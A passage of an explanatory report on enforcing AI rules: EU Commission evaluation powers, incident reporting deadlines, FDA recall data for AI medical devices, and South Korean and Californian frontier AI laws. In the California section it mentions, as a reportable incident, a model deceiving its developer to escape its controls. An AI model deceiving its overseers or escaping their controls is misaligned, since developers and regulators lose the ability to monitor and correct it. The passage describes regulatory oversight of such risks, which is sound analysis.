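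The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them, or do so by accident if the logs ended up in its training data. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. Some hacking tasks need tens of millions of tokens, so a slow connection could be such a limit. The Commission can specify minimum speeds.

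Evaluators with access to a model's weights still have to decide what to measure, including whether persuading voters with selected facts counts as manipulation. The regulation therefore still depends on tests, but it relies on the Commission instead of the provider for some of them. The Commission has less reason to want a model to pass and can see more.

The Commission needs people who can use this access. In 2025, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team working on the Act to 200. The 2026 amendment says the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but gives no number.

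The Commission can also appoint independent experts, either from its 60-member scientific panel or after a public call. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. METR has the kind of experience the Commission needs, but it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Commission would have to consider those ties. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. If the Commission is strict about them, it will have fewer experts who know the newest models, but if it is lenient, providers' competitors may doubt the result.

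In urgent cases, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Providers of the most capable models have a legal duty to evaluate them and reduce their risks, so a provider that skipped an evaluation may have broken the Act even if nobody can prove that its model is dangerous. An interim order is much harder to justify if the provider has met all its duties and the danger is still unclear.

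The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models are too new to have much of a record. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, and allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions fail.

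The European Commission has started by sending companies questions. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It had sent the requests in late August and did not name the companies. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects an offence. Regulators can quickly collect written answers from many companies at once, but these consist largely of what the companies know and choose to emphasise, so they are a weaker check than direct access.

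### Monitoring and incident reports

Providers of high-risk systems need a post-market monitoring plan, and the original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for it. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Providers can now fit their plans to their own businesses, but two companies with similar hiring tools may collect figures that can't be compared.

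Monitoring can reveal problems that no single user would notice. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool on 500 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and the tool recommends 50 people from one group and 35 from the other. The difference between 10% and 7% could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points. If the provider combines the records of 20 such employers and finds the same rates, the interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 points. The provider then has good evidence of a difference, but it still has to find out whether the tool treats equally suitable applicants differently.

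This comparison requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law gives special protection. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, if the processing is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards such as access controls and deletion afterwards. It does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

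Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, providers of the most capable general-purpose models should gather information from sources such as user feedback, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from the day the provider learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
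|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one. It also warns that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident, so providers have to set up their record-keeping beforehand.

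Incident reports alone do not show how common a problem is. Ten reports in a million uses of a model is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand. A provider that searches hard for incidents will also report more of them than a careless competitor with a worse product. Regulators would need to know how much each model is used and how each provider looks for incidents before they could compare companies.

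The rules also have a gap before release, when a model may be least understood. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and pre-release testing are generally outside the AI Act, so incidents in controlled tests may go unregulated. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's hacking exercises involved an internal research model. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks during development, but only for models they intend to market. A company that keeps a model for its own use might have no duty under the Act to report what the model does.

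Monitoring does more than any other response to solve the problem of external validity, because it observes real use rather than a simulation. A provider still has to define bias or harm before it can count cases. Monitoring also detects harms only after they occur, which is too late if they can't be undone.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The best record of what happens to AI products after an assessment comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical devices that use machine-learning software for many years. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new review. This rule suits a pump better than software that improves with more data.

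In 2022, the US Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For the eye-screening software, a plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided the new version still catches at least 90% of cases on a fixed set of test images.

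The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider specified at the first assessment. Both systems still depend on tests, but regulators judge the method in advance and the manufacturer applies it each time. This works if the target is well defined, as it is for eye disease. A developer of a general-purpose model could hardly list in advance what the model will be able to do after its next round of training.

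Recall data show how often problems appear after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty (about 6%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with little or no clinical evaluation.

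The early recalls suggest that the review missed faults that soon appeared in use. More clinical testing might have caught some of them, which is a reason to improve tests as well as monitoring. However, many of the devices were new, so their later recalls had not happened yet. The 6% is therefore too low as a lifetime figure, and the share of early recalls is probably too high. In the US, a recall can also mean a correction, such as a software update, and the device may stay in use.

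A low recall rate would not prove that the other devices work well, because somebody has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall a device. A hospital may not notice software that misses slightly more cases each year. The FDA at least knows which devices it has authorised, and manufacturers usually know who bought them. Regulators of general-purpose models have neither advantage when thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

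### South Korea and California

South Korea combines some of the same responses in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and credit. A company has to check whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its answer. The ministry's review could catch some classification mistakes, although a company that expects an unwelcome answer may not ask. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, a milder form of postponement because the duties already apply.

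South Korea has separate safety duties for very large models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, uses the same figure. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. It does not require them to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

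California relies less on the accuracy of tests than the EU does, because no official has to accept a result before a model goes on sale. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. This covers part of the gap Huijts identified in the EU's rules, though the state sees only what the developer's own assessment found.

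The law's weakness is its compute threshold. The law counts compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so its total for a model may be higher than the developer's own. But if Kaplan's figures include both, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were not "frontier models" under California law, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Lawmakers expected the definition to become outdated, so from 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change it. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to make any change.
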